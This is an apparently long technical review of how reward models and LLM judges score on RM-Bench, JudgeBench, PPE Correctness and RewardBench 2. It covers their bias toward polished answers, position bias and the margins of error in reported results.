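The three cells on the diagonal compare answers of the same style, and their average is the normal accuracy. In the cells below the diagonal, the correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one, and their average is the easy accuracy. In the cells above the diagonal, the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one, and their average is the hard accuracy. The model in the example scores 100% on easy, 100% on normal and 67% on hard, for an average of 89%. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy and 0% on hard, and a judge that flips a coin would score about 50% on all three.

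Suppose instead the model gives only 0.5 for the correct number of days and the same bonuses for style. The three correct answers then score 0.5, 1.3 and 2.0, and hard accuracy drops to 0%. If the model gives 2.0 for correctness, hard accuracy rises to 100%. The style bonuses are the same in all three cases, so a judge can improve on the hard subset without becoming less biased, as long as it becomes more certain which answer is correct.

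In one RM-Bench example, the scalar model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48, only 0.01 more than the same sentence made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's score.

RM-Bench's overall score weights its four domains equally, whatever their size. The benchmark became known for the result that the best of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, which is below chance. Its safety score of 93.4% raised even that figure. The model scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, an average of only 31% outside safety.

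Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how a language model trained against it turns out. They trained a language model against each of four scalar reward models, which shared a base model but differed in their preference data. In chat, a reward model with higher hard accuracy tended to produce a language model that relied less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark score and trained performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With four reward models of one family, this correlation is only suggestive, although they call it strong in the abstract. None of the four reward models writes out reasoning.

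### The scores reported in 2025

In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues list scores by difficulty for their own models and 30 others. The table below shows a selection and adds the gap between easy and hard accuracy. All the scores appear in *RM-R1*, but those for SteerLM and SOLAR come from the 2024 RM-Bench paper.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
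| SteerLM-70B (scalar) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | −6.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B (no written reasoning) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B | 80.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 20.5 |
| JudgeLRM | 73.2 | 66.2 | 54.8 | 18.4 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen-Instruct | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

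INF-ORM-70B had the highest average of the scalar models on the list. It scores very well on easy comparisons, where the correct answer is also the more polished one, but 47 points lower on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more polished. The best RM-R1 model drops 12.8 points. It scores 2.3 points below INF-ORM-70B on easy comparisons and 31.9 points above it on hard ones.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that a judge is accurate or neutral about style. SteerLM-70B has the gap closest to zero in the table, −6.0, but its average accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than chance. It also favors plain answers in chat, where it scores 41% on easy comparisons and 69% on hard ones, and elaborate answers in mathematics, where it scores 63% on easy comparisons and 39% on hard ones. These two biases largely cancel out in the average.

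High accuracy on the hard subset can also mislead. RM-Bench scores SOLAR, a chat model that predates the reasoning judges, by how likely it is to write each answer. Its hard accuracy of 69.4% is close to the 70.4% of RM-R1 32B from Qwen-Instruct. But in mathematics SOLAR gets 44% of easy comparisons right, 52% of normal ones and 60% of hard ones. Its choices there depend little on correctness and lean towards the plainer text, which in the hard subset is the correct answer.

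A judge that resists style should therefore combine high normal accuracy with a small drop from normal to hard. The larger RM-R1 models meet both conditions, and the best one drops only from 85.4% to 76.7%. JudgeLRM does not. Its gap of 18.4 points is much smaller than INF-ORM's, but this is partly because it does worse on easy comparisons, and its hard accuracy of 54.8% is only a little better than chance. JudgeLRM's score comes from a rival's baseline run, so it may be too low. JudgeLRM also has at most 7 billion parameters, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which leads it by about 5 points on the hard subset.

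### Checking the answer or ignoring the style

RM-R1's results may mean that reasoning weakened the judge's bias toward style, or that it made the judge more certain about which answer is correct, so the same bias changes fewer verdicts. As the February example showed, hard accuracy rises in both cases.

Comparing domains can help show whether reasoning weakens the judge's preference for style or helps it check answers. If it weakens the preference for style, it should help a lot in chat, where the wrong answer is much longer than the correct one. If it helps the judge check answers, the gains should be largest in mathematics and code, where a judge can solve the problem or trace the program.

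| Domain | INF-ORM-70B | Self-taught evaluator, 70B | RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.3 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 65.6 | 65.7 | 80.2 | 91.8 |
| Code | 56.8 | 56.3 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |

These figures average over easy, normal and hard comparisons. The best RM-R1 beats INF-ORM by 26.2 points in mathematics, 17.3 in code, 7.9 in chat and 0.6 in safety. Mathematics and code account for more than four-fifths of its overall lead. In chat, it beats the Self-taught evaluator, a 2024 judge trained on its own written judgments without reinforcement learning, by only 0.8 points.

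The two RM-R1 models support the same conclusion. The one that started from DeepSeek's distilled model scores 11.6 points higher in mathematics and 7.3 points higher in code than the one that started from Qwen-Instruct, but 1.1 points lower in chat. Better general reasoning thus went along with better checking, but with no visible gain in chat.

The detailed results for 2024 models show that chat is a cleaner test than code of whether a judge resists style. When both answers had the same style, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct program only 57% of the time, so it could barely judge code even when style wasn't a factor. In chat, it picked the correct answer 80% of the time when the styles matched and 34% of the time on the hard subset. It could usually tell which chat answer was correct, but differences in style changed its choice. RM-R1 improves less in chat than in any other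 domain except safety.

RM-R1's prompt may contribute to this. The version for the Qwen-Instruct models counts factual conversation as chat, so the judge does not have to answer the question before judging the responses. In all of RM-Bench's chat prompts, the worse response is worse because of a factual error, which a judge is more likely to catch if it works out the facts first.

Chat is also the smallest domain. Its 129 prompts give 1,161 comparisons, so the difference of 0.8 points is about nine comparisons. Each prompt has nine comparisons, which are not independent, because a judge that lacks the relevant fact is likely to fail several at once. Depending on how correlated they are, the 95% margin of error on a chat score of 74.2% is between 2.5 and 7.5 points. RM-R1's lead over the Self-taught evaluator is well within that margin, but its lead over INF-ORM may exceed it.

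Comparisons with older models are also uncertain because those models were probably scored on a somewhat different chat test. *RM-Bench* gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another. The detailed chat scores for 2024 models fit only the larger number. For example, 33.88% is 186 out of 549 comparisons, three for each of 183 prompts. Chen and colleagues use 129 prompts, as does *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later paper on removing bias from reward models, but *RM-R1* repeats the 2024 scores unchanged. The older models include SOLAR, whose chat score of 78.6% is higher than that of any RM-R1 model.

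Hard accuracy by domain would answer much of the question. *RM-Bench* reports it for the 2024 models, but *RM-R1* reports accuracy by domain and by difficulty, not by both together. Its published averages still limit what hard accuracy in chat could be. The best RM-R1 model has an overall hard accuracy of 76.7%, so its hard accuracies in the four domains must add up to about 307. If it does no better on hard comparisons than on average in any domain, which is a reasonable assumption for a judge that does not favour plain text, then mathematics, code and safety contribute at most 91.8, 74.1 and 95.4. Its hard accuracy in chat would therefore be at least 45.5% and at most 74.2%, its chat average.

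The range from 45% to 74% is wide, and its lower end would beat the 34% of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B but not the 52% of Nemotron-340B, a large scalar model from NVIDIA that was also tested in 2024. The same calculation shows that RM-R1 averages at least 60% across chat and code on the hard subset, compared with 32% for the Skywork model, so the improvement cannot come from mathematics alone. Checking answers explains most of the pattern in RM-R1's scores. It remains unclear whether the judge also became less influenced by style, and the training pairs against length bias could have had that effect without reasoning.

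The safety comparisons in RM-Bench give little evidence either way. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B already scored 97% on the hard comparisons with harmful requests, because a refusal is easy to distinguish from instructions, whatever the style. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which checks how well reward models cope with altered inputs, found far more weaknesses with the safety questions of RewardBench 2 than with those of RM-Bench. A quarter of the RM-Bench score therefore comes from a domain where strong models differ very little.

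### What the training contributes

Many differences could contribute to the lead over INF-ORM, including the base model, the training data and the pairwise format. Chen and colleagues isolate some of them by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways.

| Training | Writes reasoning | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, on the distillation pairs | No | 74.8 |
| Distillation only | Yes | 76.3 |
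| Answers only, on all pairs | No | 75.4 |
| Distillation, then answers only on all pairs | No | 76.7 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 79.1 |

RM-R1 scores 3.7 points higher than the model trained on the same data to output only the verdict. This is the developers' best evidence that reasoning itself helps, but the gain is smaller than the headline comparisons suggest. This version of RM-R1 beats INF-ORM, the best scalar model on the list, by 8.2 points, and the verdict-only model beats INF-ORM by 4.5, so more than half of the lead appears without any reasoning. Starting from DeepSeek's distilled model instead of Qwen-Instruct adds another 4.8 points, more than the gain from reasoning.

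The 3.7-point gain is probably more than chance, because the standard error of an overall score near 79% would be about 1.3 points even if all nine comparisons for a prompt moved together. Some doubt remains because each version comes from one training run. The team also reports only averages for this comparison, so the extra points could be in the hard subset or spread evenly over all three levels.

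Whitehouse and colleagues ran a similar comparison for J1, and the outcome differed at each model size. They compared J1 with three models: its starting model; EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs without online reinforcement learning; and a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning but not as a judge.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama) | 54.0 | 69.5 |
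| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, no judge training | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| EvalPlanner | 68.1 | 82.1 |
| J1 | 73.4 | 82.7 |

At the larger size, J1 scores 13.2 points above its starting model. The distilled model, which was never trained as a judge, scores 11.3 points above the same starting model. J1's lead over EvalPlanner is 0.6 points, which is too small to mean anything. When Whitehouse and colleagues changed only the reward scheme or the prompt of the 8-billion-parameter J1, its RM-Bench score ranged from 70.8 to 73.4. At the smaller size, J1's 5.3-point lead over EvalPlanner is about twice that spread, so online reinforcement learning probably helped there.

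The far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.6 on the same test, nearly 6 points above the larger J1, even though it had no specific training to resist length or formatting bias when comparing answers. Its lead suggests that a high RM-Bench score depends mostly on working out whether an answer is correct, which is consistent with the pattern in RM-R1's domain scores.

J1's scores may not be directly comparable with RM-R1's. Whitehouse and colleagues describe RM-Bench as having about 4,000 samples, which is close to the 3,981 that three comparisons per prompt would give, but the full table has nine per prompt. They also judged each pair in a single random order, so any position bias affects the result. They report only one overall score per model, without the gap between easy and hard accuracy or the split by domain, so J1's 82.7 is good evidence of accuracy but little evidence of how the judge handles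 style.

### Runs by other teams and newer models

The RM-R1 paper gives no RM-Bench score for DeepSeek-GRM, but *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which presents a competing model, does. It reports that DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 84.6% on easy comparisons, 76.5% on normal and 57.0% on hard, averaging 72.7%. The 27.6-point gap between easy and hard is about twice that of the best RM-R1 model, and the hard accuracy is slightly below the 58.7% that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4o without any judge training.

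DeepSeek-GRM gets 72.4% in chat, 59.2% in mathematics, 68.0% in code and 91.1% in safety. It is close to RM-R1 32B from Qwen-Instruct in chat and code, but 21 points behind in mathematics. DeepSeek-GRM is not trained to solve the problem first, so its weak result in mathematics fits the view that checking drives the gains. But its base model, Gemma-2-27B, may just be worse at mathematics. DeepSeek-GRM's score again comes from a rival's baseline run, so it may be too low. Still, together with JudgeLRM's result, it suggests that training a judge to reason with reinforcement learning does not reliably produce high hard accuracy.

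*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* also lists scores for RM-R1, but they add no new evidence because they are identical to the developers' own figures, apart from two swapped labels. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen have changed places, so the larger model's 83.9% appears next to the smaller one. The best RM-R1's hard accuracy of 76.7% still comes from a test by its developers.

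*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) introduced E-GRM, a generative reward model that reasons about a comparison only when it is uncertain. In its developers' test, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 79.2% on RM-Bench, with 80.0% in mathematics and 70.7% on the hard subset. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on Qwen-Instruct scored 79.1%, 80.2% and 70.4% on the same measures. If the result holds up, a judge can match that RM-R1 model without reasoning about every pair, which again makes it less likely that written reasoning is what keeps style from swaying the judge. The developers call their scores state of the art, although the best RM-R1 model had reached 83.9% a year earlier.

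By 2026 that score was no longer exceptional. Wang and colleagues' verdict-only judge, whose reasons often differed from those of human experts, scored about the same.

Scalar models have also improved since those tested in *RM-R1*, most of which date from 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes scalar models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, compared with about 72,000 for RM-R1. Its comparison table gives RM-R1 the same scores that Chen and colleagues reported for the best-of-N part of RMB, where a judge picks the best of several answers. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model averages 82.5% there, while RM-R1 32B from Qwen-Instruct averages 65.9%. This shows that the scalar models in the 2025 comparisons were weak at least partly because of their training data, and that the 32-point lead on the hard subset is over one older model, not scalar reward models in general. It does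 not show that the new scalar models resist polish, because RMB has no style traps like RM-Bench's.

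## JudgeBench and other tests of hard correctness judgments

RM-R1's gains on RM-Bench were largest in mathematics and code, where a judge can check an answer by working through it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on this skill, with harder questions and no deliberate style traps. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct (the step JudgeBench tests), and only then consider its style.

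### How JudgeBench makes and scores its pairs

The team started with difficult questions that have a known answer or a program to check solutions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept only questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For example, they would keep a question about the length of February 2100 if GPT-4o sometimes answered 28 days and sometimes 29, but drop it if GPT-4o always answered 28. This left 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

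The team expected a model that can't reliably answer a question to struggle to judge answers to it too. As in RM-Bench, one model writes both answers, so a judge can't score well by recognising a stronger model's style. Judges' tendency to favour answers from their own model also makes no difference.

A judge could also have identified the "wrong" answer by its odd format, because the automatic checkers sometimes rejected correct solutions over formatting. The team had GPT-4o-mini check each answer again and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker.

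These steps limit style cues but don't remove them. Two answers from GPT-4o can still differ in length, and the team did not match their lengths. A judge that favors longer answers loses points if the wrong answers tend to be longer and gains points if they tend to be shorter. The overall score cannot separate this effect from the judge's ability to find errors.

Position bias affects the score directly because the judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that picks one of the two answers at random each time therefore scores about 25%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as their level for random guessing, which fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that answer when the order is reversed.

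A scalar reward model gives each answer the same score in either order, so it cannot lose points for inconsistency and would score 50% by guessing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best scalar model that Tan and colleagues tested, scored 64.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same score as a pairwise judge, which is a harder task because a pairwise judge can lose points for inconsistency.

The team also asked several models to solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Solving and judging accuracy matched less closely within categories. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while in mathematics the models judged better than they solved. A higher JudgeBench score is mainly evidence that a judge has become better at solving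 problems, and only weak evidence that it has become less biased.

### J1's results and their margin of error

Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on the 350 pairs and report position-consistent accuracy. These are developer results.

| Judge | JudgeBench | J1 70B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0 | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, J1's starting model | 48.6 | +11.4 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6 | +3.4 |
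| J1 70B | 60.0 | |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 64.2 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | −8.9 |

With only 350 pairs, chance can shift a score by several points. The standard error of a score p on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For J1 this is √(0.6 × 0.4/350), or 2.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. The margin is wider for a difference between two judges because both scores are uncertain. For J1 and its starting model, the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points and a margin of about 7.

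J1's leads over its starting model and the distilled model are larger than that, as is DeepSeek-R1's lead over J1, but J1's differences from EvalPlanner and o1-mini are not. This calculation is somewhat too cautious, because all the judges read the same pairs and probably find many of the same ones hard. Even so, J1's 12-pair lead over EvalPlanner would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 37 pairs, out of 350, that one of the two judges got right and the other got wrong.

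EvalPlanner learned from the same pairs as J1, so comparing the two tests J1's training method. JudgeBench can't show whether that method was better at 70 billion parameters, but it can at 8 billion. There J1 scored 42.0%, ahead of EvalPlanner at 30.2% and the starting model at 32.3% by more than the margin. The two lower scores are not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The margin of error accounts for the choice of test pairs but not for variation between training runs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter J1 with different rewards and prompts, which scored between 40.3% and 45.4%. J1's lead at this size is larger than that 5.1-point range.

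### DeepSeek-GRM and a scalar model on PPE Correctness

PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, so its sampling error is below one point. It draws on five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE to predict how well a language model performs after training on a reward model's ratings. It reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after such training.

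Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar model that gives a score without writing any text, from the same Gemma-2-27B base as DeepSeek-GRM and on all the compatible training data. On PPE Correctness, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. With 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reached 63.2%, still 3.5 points behind the scalar model. An ordinary language-model judge that the team built on Gemma scored 58.8%, only 1 point below DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%.

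This result is serious evidence against the idea that written reasoning makes a judge better at spotting errors. The developers reported it themselves, though they had reason to prefer the opposite, and they acknowledge that scalar models do better on verifiable tasks. Whitehouse and colleagues reprint the breakdown by test, which shows which tests account for the gap.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Average |
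|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 50.1 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| … with 32 samples and meta reward model | 68.1 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) | 68.8 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 66.7 |

More than half of the scalar model's lead comes from code, where DeepSeek-GRM does no better than chance. With 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM matches the scalar model's average on the other four tests. However, the meta reward model is also a scalar model, so this version doesn't rely on written reasoning alone.

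The scalar models may succeed on code by picking up some surface feature that working programs share, rather than by checking the programs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 69.1% on MBPP-Plus but only 46.2% on MATH and 44.7% on GPQA. A model this poor at judging mathematics seems unlikely to be tracing programs line by line.

DeepSeek-GRM does better on other benchmarks. It beats the scalar model by 4.3 points on RewardBench and 11.1 on RMB, though it trails by 3.6 on PPE's human preferences.

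The amount of training data may also matter. Hong, Yu and colleagues (*Think-RM*, 2025) trained a scalar model and a reasoning model from Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of about 6,000 preference pairs. The reasoning model scored 86.4% on RewardBench and the scalar model 78.1%. In the reasoning category, which includes mathematics and code, the scores were 85.2% and 80.7%. Hong and colleagues attribute the scalar model's weakness partly to the small training set. DeepSeek's models were trained on far more data.

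Most of the reasoning model's advantage came before reinforcement learning. When trained only to imitate another model's long reasoning, it scored 85.4% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning added 0.9 points and cut the average length of its judgments from about 2,270 tokens to 1,420.

The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness, 13 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM. Whitehouse and colleagues credit their training data for this lead. But J1's starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, already scored 65.7%, so almost half of that lead existed before any judge training. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.2%, close to the much larger DeepSeek-GRM.

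The results also cast doubt on J1's biggest lead on JudgeBench, which is 14 points over the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On PPE Correctness, the distilled model scores 71.1%, only 1.8 points behind J1, and beats Llama 3.3 70B, which it does not do on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks use different questions, but they are also scored differently, because the PPE figures use a single random order of the answers. The distilled model may recognise correct answers about as well as J1 but lose points on JudgeBench because its judgments are inconsistent when the order changes.

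### Runs by other teams

The most informative outside tests come from Salesforce. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used RM-R1 and JudgeLRM as baselines for their own judge, J4R, which they also trained with reinforcement learning. They used official scores where these existed and otherwise ran each judge with its own prompt, which is fairer than using the same prompt for all. A pair counted as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. The developers of RM-R1 and JudgeLRM had focused on other benchmarks, so these tests provide missing results rather than check a published claim.

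Because JudgeBench is small and covers few kinds of reasoning, the team also built ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs of GPT-4o answers made by the same method. The questions come from logic and common-sense tests, mathematics competitions and specialist exams. The RM-R1 models in the table start from DeepSeek's distilled models.

| Judge | Prompt | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
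| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | J4R's | 38.9 | 30.2 |
| JudgeLRM 7B* | Its own | 33.7 | 11.9 |
| RM-R1 7B* | Its own | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| RM-R1 14B | Its own | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| RM-R1 32B | Its own | 54.3 | 46.4 |
| CompassJudger 32B | J4R's | 54.6 | 46.5 |
| J4R 7B | J4R's | 56.9 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | J4R's | 74.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | J4R's | 83.7 | 73.1 |

\* Systematic problems with the output format.

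JudgeLRM scores below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from, on both tests, and well below the 25% expected from random guessing on ReasoningJudgeBench. Xu and colleagues mark JudgeLRM and the smallest RM-R1 as having trouble producing verdicts in the required format, so the low scores may reflect unreadable output as much as poor judgment. Training may therefore not have made JudgeLRM a worse judge of hard questions. A developer using either judge would face the same formatting problem, though a more forgiving program for reading the verdicts might avoid it.

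The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 does about as well as CompassJudger 32B, which learned by imitating written judgments without reinforcement learning. CompassJudger may be better, because Xu and colleagues found that their prompt lowered its JudgeBench score by 4.6 points, from about 59% with its own prompt. RM-R1 also wrote an average of 1,792 tokens per judgment on JudgeBench, compared with 213 for CompassJudger, without gaining a visible advantage. The models differ in base model and data, so this comparison can't support a firm conclusion about reinforcement learning.

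RM-R1's results again depend heavily on the subject. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its largest model gets 69% of the mathematics pairs right, 15 points more than GPT-4o. On specialist subjects it gets 28%, 11 points less than GPT-4o and statistically no better than flipping a coin for each verdict. A judge can verify a calculation by reasoning at length, but it can't get facts it never learned that way.

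Xu and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence in favour of reinforcement learning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger further on about 10,000 pairs, using different methods:

| Further training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 |
| Imitation of a larger model's judgments | 42.9 | 33.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 46.6 | 38.8 |
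| GRPO | 52.0 | 41.3 |

The judge trained with GRPO scores 9 points higher than the one trained by imitation on JudgeBench and 8 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench, both more than sampling error would explain. It beats the untrained judge by only 3 to 4 points, which just reaches the margin of error on the larger test. J4R's higher scores come from a further change to GRPO that targets answer order. The team had an interest in these results because it was arguing for its own reinforcement learning method, and it gave the imitation-trained judge a fairly weak teacher, Llama 3.1 70B.

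The training that produced J4R lowered the judge's performance outside reasoning, with its score on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness falling from 83.3% to 77.8%.

Other comparison tables in rivals' papers add little because they repeat the developers' scores. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reprints J1's scores next to results for its own judge, which can execute code. *ReasonGRM* (2025) gives the same RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for RM-R1 as the developers did. Whitehouse and colleagues likewise took DeepSeek-GRM's PPE scores from Liu and colleagues.

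Other groups have tested some of the models that J1 was compared with, which provides an indirect check on its JudgeBench results. *JudgePanel* (2026), which presents a competing judge, gives Llama 3.3 70B a score of 46.9% when the model must be right in both response orders, close to the 48.6% that Whitehouse and colleagues report in J1's table. For DeepSeek-R1, however, they report 68.9%, while Tan and colleagues got 73.1% and Xu and colleagues 74.9%. The score for J1's starting model therefore looks accurate, but J1 may trail the best reasoning models by 13 to 15 points instead of 9.

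### Why JudgeBench scores disagree

The largest discrepancies come from how teams treat answer order. *JudgePanel* reports that Llama 3.3 70B scores 63.1% on plain accuracy, 16 points more than when it must be right in both orders. J1 70B scores 68.9% in one order and 72.6% in the other, but 60.0% when it must be right in both. A rival with a single-order score of 65% would look better than J1 if compared with that 60%, even though J1 scores higher in either single order.

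Whether the prompt allows ties can also affect scores. GPT-4o scored 56.6% in Tan and colleagues' run, which allowed ties, and 50.3% in Xu and colleagues' run, which used a version of the same prompt without them. When ties are allowed, a judge that leans slightly towards the first answer can declare a tie when the correct answer comes second and still get credit for the pair. Without ties, the pair counts as wrong if the judge picks the first answer. The model version or other settings may explain part of the 6-point difference.

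Teams also use different sets of pairs. Tan and colleagues made 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to see how much the choice of answering model matters. Claude scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs of its own, and most other models also scored lower on Claude's pairs. The Llama percentages in *JudgePanel* fit a test of all 620 pairs from the two sets, while J1's results cover only the 350 GPT-4o pairs.

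The prompt can change what a score means, even when the pairs and the treatment of order are the same. DeepSeek-R1's overall scores in the runs by Tan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues differ by less than 2 points, but Tan's team reports 93% in coding and 59% in knowledge, while Xu's team reports 71% in both. Scores for a single category are especially unstable, as there are only 42 coding pairs.

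### RewardBench 2 and current models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with a harder test built on new human-written prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. It has 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Each case outside the ties category has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing earns 25% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

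This format suits DeepSeek-GRM, which can score several answers in one prompt. RM-R1, JudgeLRM and the main version of J1 judge two answers at a time, so a tester has to run a knockout tournament or compare every pair, and the result depends partly on that choice. The comparisons in *RM-R1*, *J1* and *ReasonGRM* use the original RewardBench, which is less informative about hard cases.

General-purpose models have since scored well above the 2025 judges. Tan and colleagues had already measured 80.9% on JudgeBench for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, and Xu and colleagues measured 83.7% for o1. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores for each current model. Kimi K3 gets 93.5% and 80.5% on JudgeBench, and 94.4% and 93.7% on RewardBench 2. Qwen 3.6 27B, which is smaller than the largest RM-R1, gets 90.9% and 87.0% on JudgeBench.

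The JudgeBench percentages in *JudgeProfile* are consistent with a set of 154 pairs, the size of the knowledge category, so they are not comparable with scores on all 350 pairs. In Xu and colleagues' runs, o1 scored 78.6% in that category and RM-R1 32B scored 45.5%. Differences in scoring could explain some of the gap between RM-R1 and the 2026 models. Newer models may also have seen some JudgeBench questions in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2024.

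## Position bias: does the verdict survive swapping the answers?

J1 70B scores about 11 points lower on JudgeBench when it must pick the correct answer in both orders, because some of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Suppose a judge reads the February pair twice, once with the plain, correct answer first and once with the polished, wrong answer first. It can be right both times, wrong both times, or right only once because its verdict changed with the order.

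### Right in both orders, flipped, or wrong in both

These outcomes divide any set of pairs into three shares that add up to 100%. A flipped pair is right in exactly one of its two orders, so it counts for half when a tester averages accuracy over both orders:

mean accuracy = position-consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate

Three useless judges show why the split matters:

| Judge | Right in both | Flipped | Wrong in both | Mean accuracy |
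|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin once per pair and keeps the result | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

None of these judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, yet their position-consistent accuracy ranges from 0% to 50%. A judge can therefore score higher on that measure by becoming more consistent, without getting better at identifying the correct answer. Mean accuracy distinguishes gains in consistency from gains in identifying the correct answer.

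The formula fits some published results closely. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter J1 with a reward for consistency. On PPE Correctness, this version was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs and flipped on 28.7%. The formula gives 43.9 + 14.35, or 58.25%, and the measured mean is 58.3%. For the standard J1 of the same size, it gives 57.5% against a measured 58.8%. Unreadable verdicts could explain the gap, because a pair with one correct and one unreadable verdict raises the measured mean without counting as a flip, so splits calculated this way are approximate.

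J1's RM-Bench and RewardBench scores come from judging each pair in a single random order, so they estimate its mean accuracy over the two orders. Position bias does not inflate these scores, but they include an unknown number of pairs on which J1 would change its verdict if the answers were swapped. *JudgePanel* reports results for Llama 3.3 70B, J1's starting model, that give an idea of how large that number could be. When Llama must be right in both orders, its score drops from 73.6% to 62.4% on RM-Bench and from 84.5% to 79.8% on RewardBench.

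### J1: training on both orders and rewarding consistency

J1's developers tried three remedies for position bias. The simplest was to train on each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives their results on PPE Correctness. The "wrong in both" column is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares, so it also includes some unreadable verdicts.

| Pairwise judge | Right in both | Flipped | Wrong in both | Mean accuracy |
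|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, J1's starting model | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 54.4 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 37.3 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 52.7 |
| J1 8B, one random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| J1 8B, both orders (standard version) | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 58.8 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 58.3 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 72.6 |

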